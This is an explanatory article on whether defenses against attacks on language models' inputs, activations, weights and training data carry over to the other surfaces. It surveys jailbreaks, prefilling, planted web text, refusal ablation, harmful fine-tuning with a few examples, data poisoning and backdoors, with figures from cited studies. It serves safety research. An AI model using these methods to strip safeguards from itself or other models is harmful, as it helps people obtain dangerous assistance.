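# Does robustness transfer between attacks on a model's inputs, weights and training data?

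## Where a model can be attacked, and what it means for robustness to transfer

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to make those systems robust, meaning able to withstand attacks. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of the work concerns misuse. Developers train a model to decline requests for help with, say, a cyberattack, and attackers try to get the help anyway, sometimes by wording the request cleverly. An attacker with more access can also interfere with the model's internal computation, change its weights (the stored numbers used in that computation), or plant bad examples in its training data.

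Researchers mostly build and test a defense against only one of these attacks. Robustness transfer is the protection that such a defense gives against the others. It matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out, modify without oversight by the original developer. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models give no results from tests in which someone alters the model itself.

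### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists largely of billions of stored numbers, called weights. It runs text through a long series of layers. Each layer uses the weights to compute intermediate numbers, called activations or latents, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next word.

Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and in doing so learns facts and skills, including some that its developers don't want it to have. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to behave properly under the attacks that succeed. The developer hopes that the model will also resist attacks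 that nobody generated during training.

### The four attack surfaces

An attack surface is a point where an attacker can act on a model. Language models have four: inputs, activations, weights and training data.

The input is the easiest part of a model for an attacker to reach. A user whose request is refused can ask again within a science-fiction story, or in Scots Gaelic, and sometimes get an answer. This is a jailbreak, and it requires only the ability to send text to the model, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call query access in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some attackers reach the input indirectly, by planting text in a web page that the model will later read. Others use prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer. These attacks happen while the model is in use, and their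 effects end with the conversation because the weights don't change.

To change a model's activations, an attacker generally has to run the model on a machine they control, because a chat window gives no access to these intermediate numbers. Researchers have found that a pattern in the activations, called a "direction", accompanies refusals. A hobbyist running a downloaded chatbot on a home computer can cancel that direction whenever the model runs, and the model then largely stops refusing. This is called refusal ablation, or abliteration. It too happens during use, and it lasts only while the hobbyist keeps canceling the direction, unless they write the change into the weights.

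Attacking a model's weights requires being able to change its stored numbers, which anyone can do with an open-weight model and could do with a stolen copy of a closed one. The attack happens after the developer has finished training, and the change persists in the altered copy. "Uncensored" models are a common example. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary hardware, so deleting the original achieves little. Besides retraining, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing them less precisely) and merging two models as methods of attack, and reports that current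 safeguards typically fail across the range.

Data poisoning, the attack on training data, comes earliest. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get examples into the data the developer collects. Vassilev and colleagues describe spammers who sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's filter had learned to block, so that later malicious mail would pass. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with Twitter users, was online for less than a day in 2016. Both systems kept learning after release, so attackers could feed them examples through ordinary use. The effect of poisoning lasts because training carries it into the weights. It can also stay hidden, as with a backdoor, which produces the planted behavior only when the input contains a particular trigger.

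Harmful fine-tuning, the further training of a released model on harmful examples to undo its safeguards, involves both the weights and the training data. *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a fine-tuning attack as one that changes the model's parameters (its weights) through poisoned data. Someone who holds the weights can choose the examples, train for as long as they like, and edit the weights directly if training doesn't work. A customer of a fine-tuning service, who uploads examples and gets access to the customized model, can change the weights only through the data.

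The NIST taxonomy files both cases under "model control", which seems reasonable for a catalog of attacks but hides a difference in which defenses can work. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defenses by when they act: before the model's release, during fine-tuning, or afterwards as a repair. A company that runs the fine-tuning can use all three and can also screen the customer's file, though attackers have learned to write data that passes the screening. If the model's weights are public, only defenses built in before release help. So a claim that a model "resists harmful fine-tuning" means little unless we know who did the fine-tuning.

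### Suppressing a behavior and removing a capability

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but mostly leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier account by Jain and colleagues, in which fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model, and a little more training brings them back.

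The alternative is unlearning, which is training intended to remove the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. This implies that robustness should transfer, because removing a capability should defeat every attack that works by unlocking it, whichever surface the attack comes from. A defense that only suppresses a behavior may leave a different way around it on each surface.

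Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, let an attacker fine-tune a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, then asked the model about other unlearned facts that nobody could guess from the first set. If the model could answer, the information must still have been in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, this attack recovered 88% of the accuracy that the model had before unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accordingly puts most gradient-based methods at the lowest of three levels, behavioral suppression, which holds only against people sending ordinary prompts. Methods at the second level weaken the internal representations, but an attacker may still recover part of the knowledge. The third level, true forgetting, would hold against an attacker with the weights, and the survey calls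 it an open challenge.

Tests run right after a defense is applied cannot distinguish these levels, so researchers also measure tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to weights or activations. For unlearning, *DETER* (2026) describes this as how hard it is to recover the suppressed capability. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) checks whether an unwanted behavior returns after further training on the data that first produced it, and after further training on harmless reasoning exercises.

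O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their models' training data, but found that the models could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

### Four meanings of "transfer"

Researchers report at least four different findings that a reader could take for evidence of transfer.

Strictly speaking, robustness transfers when a defense built on one surface lowers the success of attacks on another. Showing this requires comparing a defended model with the same model without the defense, and attacking both models on both surfaces.

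Models that are vulnerable to one attack also tend to be vulnerable to others. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran 11 attacks on 65 models that had undergone unlearning. Three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses, but it does not show that fixing one weakness fixes the rest. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models were derived from one model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

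An attack's success on one surface can also predict or bound success on another. In the same experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so an evaluator could use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. This relation is an observation, whereas some others follow from the mathematics alone because a prompt can act only through the activations. It isn't evidence that defenses transfer, since a defense that stopped every prompt but no fine-tuning would also satisfy the bound. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that the jailbreak prompts that work better on an untouched model also tend to do more damage when an attacker builds them into the fine-tuning data.

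Finally, a defense that withstands attacks on each surface separately may still fail against a combined attack, which uses two surfaces together. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data gave strong resistance to fine-tuning, while circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful content, stopped the model from using dangerous passages in the prompt. When they put both defenses into one model, an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages still succeeded.

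### A measure of transfer, and what goes into it

The strict sense lends itself to a simple number. Take the fall in risk on the surface that the defense did not train on, and divide it by the fall on the surface that it did:

transfer ratio = (U₀ − U₁) / (T₀ − T₁)

Here T is the risk under attack on the trained surface, U is the risk under attack on the untrained one, and 0 and 1 mark the undefended and defended models. Suppose that training against jailbreaks cuts their success rate from 80% to 20%, and cuts that of harmful fine-tuning from 90% to 75%. The ratio is 15/60, or 0.25, which means that a quarter of the protection carried over. A ratio of zero means that none did, and a negative ratio means that the defense made the untrained surface more vulnerable.

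The ratio doesn't measure the risk that remains, which is still 75% in this example. It is also unstable when the defense barely works on its own surface, because the denominator is then close to zero. And it depends on how hard the attackers tried, since a longer fine-tuning run might eliminate the 15 points. Benchmarks that test the same models against attacks on several surfaces, like the one by Che and colleagues, supply the four measurements used to calculate the ratio.

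The measurements mainly use three metrics. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains compliance. A request usually counts as a success if any one of several attempts works, so making more attempts can raise the ASR. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. The paper also shows that ASR depends heavily on the judge. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a second AI model graded the answers for substance. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final answers had merely translated the request back into English. A transfer ratio would therefore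 be useless if it mixed judges, or if it allowed 25 attempts on one surface and a single attempt on the other.

The instructions for the stricter judge came from StrongREJECT, a test that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built around 313 forbidden requests in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets two marks from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. The test rescales each mark to run from 0 to 1 and averages the two. A rambling, evasive answer therefore scores near 0 even though the model never refused. Souly and colleagues graded this way because the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusals also tended to make the answers worse.

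WMDP-Bio measures knowledge instead of willingness. Its four-option questions cover biology that is adjacent to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous, and *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 of them. Li and colleagues, who created the test, argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need, but that a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous. Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a defended model that scores 35% or 40% may know very little.

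None of these measures distinguishes a safe model from a broken one. A model that produces only gibberish never complies with a harmful request and scores at chance on biology questions. Attacks can also break a model, since rough fine-tuning can leave it agreeing to every request but unable to carry any out competently. For that reason, Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10%.

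Che and colleagues score defenses by subtracting the loss in general ability from the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, then scaling the result so that 1 means perfect unlearning with no loss in general ability. Their results for TAR, a defense that trains against simulated fine-tuning, show why the subtraction is necessary. After the most effective tampering attack, the TAR model answered only 36% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with at least 57% for every other method. Its transfer ratio from tampering to prompts is above 1. But its conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, it struggled to write fluent sentences, and its unlearning score was 0.09.

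## How changes to inputs, activations, weights and training data are related mathematically

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights. An attacker can change the result by changing either the numbers or the weights, so at a single layer an input attack and a weight attack can have exactly the same effect. This is a reason to expect some robustness to transfer. But the equivalence is limited, and experiments on image classifiers suggest that making a model robust to weight attacks gives it some protection against input attacks, with little or no transfer in the reverse direction.

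### Copying an input change with a weight change

The input to a layer is a list of numbers (a vector) x, and the layer's weights are a grid of numbers (a matrix) W. The layer multiplies them to get Wx. Most layers then apply another function to Wx, but we can leave it out because it gives the same output whenever Wx is the same.

Suppose an attacker adds d to the input. The layer now computes W(x + d), which is Wx + Wd. To get the same result by changing the weights, the attacker needs a matrix D for which Dx = Wd. One choice is

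D = W d xᵀ / |x|²

where xᵀ is x written as a row and |x|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying D by x produces xᵀx, which equals |x|² and cancels the denominator, leaving Wd. Therefore

W(x + d) = (W + D)x

For example, let W = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. The input x = (3, 4) gives (6, 4), and adding d = (0.5, 0) to x changes the output to (7, 4). The weight change D = (Wd)xᵀ/|x|² gives the same output for the original x. Here Wd = (1, 0) and |x|² = 25, so the first row of D is (3/25, 4/25), or (0.12, 0.16), and the second row is zero. Applied to x, D adds 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1 to the first output, as the input change did.

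On the input (4, −3), D adds 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the output is (8, −3) with or without the attack. D also leaves the output unchanged for any other input at right angles to x. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that D is the smallest weight change that copies the effect on x, with size measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here D has size 0.2, the shift in the output (1) divided by the length of x (5).

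Most inputs are not at right angles to x, and D changes the output for all of them. It adds 2 to the first output for (6, 8), 0.12 for (1, 0), and −1 for (−3, −4). Changing the weights therefore affects the outputs for nearly all inputs, whereas changing one input affects only the output for that input. When each input has two numbers, an attacker can choose D to produce any output shifts on (3, 4) and (4, −3), but those two shifts determine the shift on every other input. In a layer that takes n numbers, the attacker can choose the shifts on n linearly independent inputs, which then determine the shifts on the rest.

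Reproducing a weight change by changing the input is harder. To match the effect of a weight change D on the input x, an attacker needs an input change d for which Wd = Dx. With W = diag(2, 1), a solution always exists, but it depends on x. With W = diag(2, 0), there may be no solution, because the second output is zero for every input. A weight change can make that output nonzero, so weight attackers can produce behavior that no input could.

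### Prompts as implicit weight updates

Dherin and colleagues use the identity to describe what a prompt does inside a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer consists of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from the earlier text, and a small network called an MLP processes the result. Call the attention layer's output A(x) when the model reads only the current token (a word or piece of a word) x, and A(C, x) when the context C comes before it. The context changes what reaches the MLP, so the difference A(C, x) − A(x) plays the part of d. By the identity, we could delete the context, change the MLP's first weight matrix by

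ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

and get the same output. The model never performs this update, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. They also cover blocks with skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged and require an additional vector update. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to every position in the text, to later blocks, and to blocks that include layer normalization, a rescaling step.

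Dherin and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. When they removed the prompt and altered the weights instead, the outputs of the transformer's blocks matched the originals to about one part in a million, which mostly confirms the algebra. In a more interesting test, the implicit updates and real fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error at similar rates and changed the weights in similar directions. They also rewrite the implicit updates as steps of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, but acknowledge that any series of additive updates can be written that way.

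ΔW depends on x, which is the main reason not to treat a jailbreak as a fine-tuning attack or assume that a defense against one will stop the other. Each new token requires a new update, and Dherin and colleagues note that in a general transformer no single fixed update reproduces a context's effect exactly. They did find an approximate one by fitting a single weight change to as many as 100 different queries in a one-layer transformer, again on linear regression. The fit to new queries improved as the number of fitted queries grew.

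A prompt is therefore more flexible than a weight attack in that its implicit update can differ from token to token, but less flexible in that it can produce only the updates that some text gives rise to. A model that behaved safely under every weight change up to a certain size, including changes that vary from token to token, would also resist every prompt whose implicit updates stayed below that size. But neither paper measures the implicit updates that jailbreaks produce, so this work doesn't show whether a realistic defense would cover them.

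### When robustness to activation changes covers input changes

The relation between activations and inputs is simpler. A model can be split in two at some layer, so that the first part turns an input x into activations h(x) and the second part computes the answer from h(x) alone. Suppose the defended model answers safely for h(x) + δ, for every change δ in some set S. Then it also answers safely for any altered input x′ where h(x′) − h(x) is in S, because the second part receives activations that it already handles safely.

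So a model that is robust to every activation change in S is also robust to every input change whose effect at that layer falls in S. This holds however the attacker found x′, even if the developer has never seen a similar input. That is much of the appeal of latent adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs activations during training.

A model that is safe under every possible setting of its activations is also safe on every possible prompt. But Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that some activations do not correspond to any real input. A model could therefore be safe on every possible prompt and still fail when someone sets its activations directly.

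S is hard to choose in practice. Casper and colleagues, like most researchers, let S contain all changes up to some length ε. They search S for the most damaging change, then adjust the weights to reduce the damage. But a realistic input attack may change the activations by more than ε. In the earlier example, W turned an input change of length 0.5 into an activation change of length 1, so training with ε = 0.6 would not have covered it. Ten such layers in a row could multiply a change's length by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

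Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive a bound of this kind for a simple network. If an attacker can change each number in the input by at most ε, then no activation at a later layer changes by more than ε times the product of the norms of the layers in between. (To compute a layer's norm, add up the absolute values in each row of its weight matrix and take the largest sum.) A developer could in principle make S as large as this bound, but S would then contain an enormous number of activations that no attack produces, and a model trained to ignore all of them might also be unable to tell ordinary inputs apart.

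Jailbreaks fit the argument even less well than altered images do. An attacker who turns a request into a short story changes nearly every word, so there's no reason to expect the activations to stay close to those of the original request. The story also has more tokens, and the activations at the extra tokens have no counterparts in the original.

Training does not guarantee security against all of S, because the developer trains only on the damaging changes that a search finds, and others within the same limit may remain. Securing a model against two sets of changes also does not guarantee security against mixtures of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) constructs a classification task with two kinds of attack, one that makes small changes to every number in the input and one that can concentrate a limited total change on a few of them. A classifier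 can keep its error at or below 35% when the attacker may use either kind, but no classifier can withstand attacks that blend the two. A linear model that is robust to both kinds is also robust to the blends. Language models are not linear, which is one reason to test combined attacks separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did with fine-tuning and dangerous passages in the prompt.

### Removing a direction from activations or from weights

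The matrix D copies an activation change for one input. Some activation changes, however, follow the same rule for every input, and a single weight edit can copy those completely. Refusal ablation is an example. Let r be a direction of length 1. To remove it from the activations h, subtract the part of h that lies along r, which gives (I − r rᵀ)h, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. If the next step is to multiply by W, the result is W(I − r rᵀ)h. An attacker gets the same result by leaving the activations alone and replacing W with

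W′ = W(I − r rᵀ)

Removing the direction r = (0.6, 0.8), which is the direction of (3, 4), from the earlier matrix W = diag(2, 1) gives a matrix with rows (1.28, −0.96) and (−0.48, 0.36). The new matrix sends (3, 4) to (0, 0) and still sends (4, −3) to (8, −3). It also sends their sum, (7, 1), to (8, −3), because the edit removes only the part of an input that lies along r, and it does this for every input without a separate adjustment.

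This holds for one matrix, but removing a direction from a whole language model requires editing all the matrices that write it into the activations, or all those that read it. The attack in Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, edits one layer at a time and multiplies r rᵀ by a strength of 1, 1.5 or 2. A strength of 1 is the exact removal described above, and a strength of 2 reverses the direction.

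For this attack, then, the choice between editing activations and editing weights is mostly a matter of convenience. A defense that resists removing r from the activations also resists the matching weight edit, because the two produce identical numbers. It might not resist other weight edits.

### Fine-tuning and poisoning as paths through the weights

An attacker who fine-tunes a model changes its weights indirectly, through training. Each training step computes a gradient, the direction in which the loss (the measure of error) rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The next step does the same with new examples.

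For a single layer and a single example x, the gradient is e xᵀ, where e describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. Like D, this is a column multiplied by the row xᵀ. In the running example, suppose the loss falls as the first output rises, so that e = (−1, 0). One training step with a step size of 0.04 then changes W by exactly the D computed earlier. So at one layer, a fine-tuning step on x has the same effect on x as some shift in the layer's output. It also changes the layer's output for every other input except those at right angles to x, which helps to explain how training on some harmful requests can affect a model's answers to others.

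Data poisoning works through the same gradient steps, except that the developer takes them. If a fraction p of the examples in a step are poisoned, the gradient is (1 − p) times the average gradient over the clean examples plus p times the average gradient over the poisoned ones. The attacker influences only the second term and does not control the number or size of the steps.

We can limit how far training moves the weights. Let θ₀ be all the weights at the start and θ_T the weights after T steps, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the lengths of the steps. Since a straight line is the shortest route between two points,

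|θ_T − θ₀| ≤ s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T

The containment argument also applies to weights. If a safeguard holds for all weights within a distance R of the released model, then every fine-tuning attack whose step lengths add up to less than R fails.

If each step has length s, the sum over T steps is Ts, so the safeguard is guaranteed to survive only the first R/s steps. With R = 1 and s = 0.01, that is 100 steps. Longer training won't necessarily break the safeguard, since steps can double back. But someone who has the weights can keep training or take larger steps, so a small R makes an attack harder without preventing it. Kuo and colleagues trained TAR, the defense against simulated fine-tuning, with attacks of 4 to 16 steps. An attacker who takes 1,000 steps of the same length can move the weights more than 60 times as far as the longest of these.

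For poisoning, the relevant distance is between the model the developer got and the one that clean data would have produced. Distance from the starting weights is a poor measure because training on clean data also moves the weights a long way. If p is small, one poisoned step separates the two models only slightly. After that, however, even clean examples produce different gradients in the two models, so the gap can grow without further poisoning.

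The size of a change is also a crude measure of the damage it does, because a small change in a well-chosen direction can do more damage than a large one in a random direction. Researchers have measured this difference in image classifiers.

### Weight changes as training for input attacks

Image classifiers are convenient for testing these ideas because pixels, like weights, are numbers that an attacker can change by small amounts. The usual input attack alters every pixel slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the classifier mislabels it. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on such images.

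*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) adds a weight attack to adversarial training. At each step, the method alters the images to cause as much error as possible, then alters the weights to increase the error further. It computes the training update with both changes in place, then removes the weight change and applies the update to the original weights. The method limits the attack on each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5%. An absolute limit would mean little because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged.

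They attack both the inputs and the weights because an attack on an image finds the worst case for that image, while an attack on the weights finds a worst case for a whole batch of images. Random weight changes raised the error noticeably only when they were about as large as the weights themselves. Changes chosen by the attack did much more damage at about 1/200 of that size.

The added weight attack improved resistance to altered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the best accuracy under attack rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. Accuracy under attack at the end of training rose more, from 44.44% to 54.73%. Ordinary adversarial training overfits badly, so the model becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones. One model reached 84% accuracy under attack on training images but 43% on test images. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization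 to Flat Minima* (2021) also finds that models are more robust on new images when their error under attack changes little as the weights move, but that weight perturbation reduces the overfitting without eliminating it.

This isn't strictly robustness transfer, because the models trained on changes to both images and weights and were scored only against attacks on images. Isolating the effect of the weights requires models trained on weight changes alone. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) study such models in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) perturbs a model's weights during training but leaves the images unaltered. Its inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary images, not protection from attacks. Zhang and colleagues use the same one-layer picture to argue that SAM should help against attacks anyway, because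 a change to W and a change to x both shift the product Wx, and later layers that tolerate one shift may tolerate the other.

SAM made models more robust to input attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy under a standard suite of attacks was 11.4% with ordinary training, 25.4% with SAM, and 57.5% with adversarial training. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.5% to 64.2%, while SAM raised it to 78.7%. SAM achieved 30% of adversarial training's gain in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, 38% on CIFAR-10, and 26% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set. In a small language model that classifies film reviews, SAM cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 84.1% to 74.5% and of another from 22.7% to 17.1%.

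These shares are not transfer ratios, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well SAM protects against attacks on the weights. The attacks they did run were also mild. They could change an image by at most a quarter as much as the attacks used in the adversarial training that reached 57.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests why the effect is modest. They consider a linear classifier that can rely on one robust feature, which small attacks cannot flip, or on many weak features, which small attacks can flip. Each weak feature has average strength η. Adversarial training with input changes up to ε multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by η/(η − ε). SAM with weight changes up to a small ε multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the first factor is 2 and the second is about 1.002. The two values of ε measure different things, so they aren't directly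 comparable, but SAM evidently needs far larger perturbations to get the same result.

### Input training and weight attacks

Tsai and colleagues tested whether robustness transfers between inputs and weights in either direction. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, then attacked images and weights together at many combinations of strength. The network trained on altered images was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary network. The network trained for robustness to weight changes did only slightly better than the ordinary one on altered images.

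Their error bounds help explain how a model can be robust to changes in its weights but not its inputs, or the reverse. If an attacker can change every weight in a layer by ε, the output moves by at most ε times the total size of the numbers entering the layer. If the attacker can change every input by ε, the output moves by at most ε times the largest total size of the weights in any row. In the running example, with ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 for weight changes and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 for input changes. Sensitivity to weight changes thus depends on how large the activations are, and sensitivity to input changes depends on how large the weights are. Training that reduces one sensitivity can leave the other unchanged or increase it.

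Tsai and colleagues got the best results by combining adversarial training on images with a penalty on sensitivity to weight changes. This did about 24% better than adversarial training alone, averaged over all the attack strengths. They used a penalty because they considered adversarial training against weight changes "not meaningful", since attacker and defender would be adjusting the same numbers. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this objection is too strong, at least when the attack on the weights is temporary.

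A later experiment weakly supports Tsai and colleagues' result for input training. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set growing shares of a digit classifier's weights to zero to imitate faults in a chip. Networks trained on adversarially altered images lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, with a clear gap once more than 20% of the weights had failed. But the results varied widely between runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over five runs. The adversarially trained networks also had five extra rounds of training, which could account for some of the difference. The experiment also tested random faults rather than deliberate attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about robustness to attacks on weights.

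### Bit errors in weights, inputs and activations

The most complete comparison comes from research on hardware. Running chips at low voltage saves energy but flips some of the bits in their memory, and attackers can also flip chosen bits. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to tolerate these flips. They kept all the weights within a narrow range, which forces a network to spread its computation over more of them, and flipped random bits in the weights during training.

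Training a network on random errors in its weights also helped protect it against deliberate ones. An attacker who could flip 320 bits in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights raised its error rate to 91%, which is no better than guessing. Limiting the range of the weights cut this to 61%, adding random flips during training cut it to 34%, and training on deliberately chosen flips cut it to 26%. With 640 chosen flips, even the best network was wrong 77% of the time. Stutz and colleagues found it surprising that random training worked, because training on random changes to images generally gives little protection against chosen ones. They point out that it flipped around 880,000 bits at a time, far more than the attacker could.

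They then flipped random bits in the inputs and activations as well. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with different kinds of flips. All the networks had the same limit on the range of their weights.

| Bits flipped in training | No flips | 1% of weight bits | 0.5% of input bits | 0.5% of activation bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 7.04 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
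| Weights | 4.62 | 6.36 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| Weights and inputs | 5.50 | 7.49 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| Activations | 5.43 | 7.96 | 21.90 | 10.16 |
| Weights, inputs and activations | 9.16 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

Stutz and colleagues conclude that training on weight errors helps against activation errors but not against input errors. The improvement on activation errors is small, from 21.58% to 19.83%, and inconsistent. A network trained with a lower rate of weight errors got 24.94%, which is worse than the 21.58% for the network trained with none.

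Training on activation errors more than halved the error rate from activation flips but barely changed the error rate from input flips. This is consistent with the containment argument, because flipping bits in an image presumably shifts the activations in ways that random activation flips seldom reproduce, so those shifts fall outside the set the network learned to handle.

Protecting one surface sometimes made another more vulnerable. Adding input errors to the training on weight errors cut the error rate under input flips from 22.40% to 9.10%, but raised the error rate under activation flips from 19.83% to 25.83%. Only the network trained on all three kinds of error kept every rate below 14%, and it made almost twice as many mistakes as the first network when no bits were flipped.

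## Defenses trained on prompts, tested under fine-tuning

Training image classifiers on altered inputs did little or nothing to protect them against changes to their weights. Results for language models are similar. A model that has learned to refuse harmful prompts, even cleverly worded ones, usually stops refusing after a little fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about why. If prompt attacks and fine-tuning exploit the same weakness, repairing it should help protect against both.

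### Refusal training and R2D2

Refusal training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests. Most requests in the training data are plainly worded, so attackers look for inputs the training did not cover. Some automate this search with algorithms such as GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG searches for an optimized suffix, a string of characters that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

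R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is adversarial training against such suffixes. GCG keeps searching for suffixes that defeat the current version of the model, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite them. The model learns to refuse across a wider range of inputs, but the procedure doesn't test whether it would still refuse if its weights were changed.

Models trained to resist adversarial prompts mostly don't stay robust under fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, tested several defended models against five fine-tuning attacks. The refusal-trained model and the R2D2 model both resisted jailbreaks before fine-tuning. Afterwards, attacks on each succeeded more than 77% of the time on average, compared with 61.7% for TAR. Both rates were between 77% and 100%, so R2D2 did at most 23 points better than ordinary refusal training.

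### Undoing safeguards with ten examples

A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The share of 330 test requests whose answers received the highest harmfulness rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples and five training steps raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%.

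Another of their experiments tests transfer more directly. They fine-tuned models on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught the models to adopt a completely obedient persona. Before fine-tuning, the models gave none of the most harmful answers when the prompt described this persona. After fine-tuning, with the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such answers to 87.3% of requests and Llama-2 to up to 72.1%. Resisting the persona in a prompt did not protect the models once they had been trained on it.

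Even harmless training did some damage. One pass through Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and *Jailbreak-Tuning* found in 2025 that the original attacks no longer worked on commercial fine-tuning services, which had better moderation by then.

### The shallow alignment account

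In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that prefilling, optimized suffixes and fine-tuning all exploit the same flaw, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow alignment.

Suppose x is a harmful request, and h is a harmful answer whose first token is h₁. The probability of the whole answer is

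P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can reduce this product to zero by making the probability of h₁ zero, even if the probability of the rest given h₁ stays at 1. The model then looks safe, but anyone who can get it to produce h₁ will get the rest.

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write training examples don't normally include answers that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

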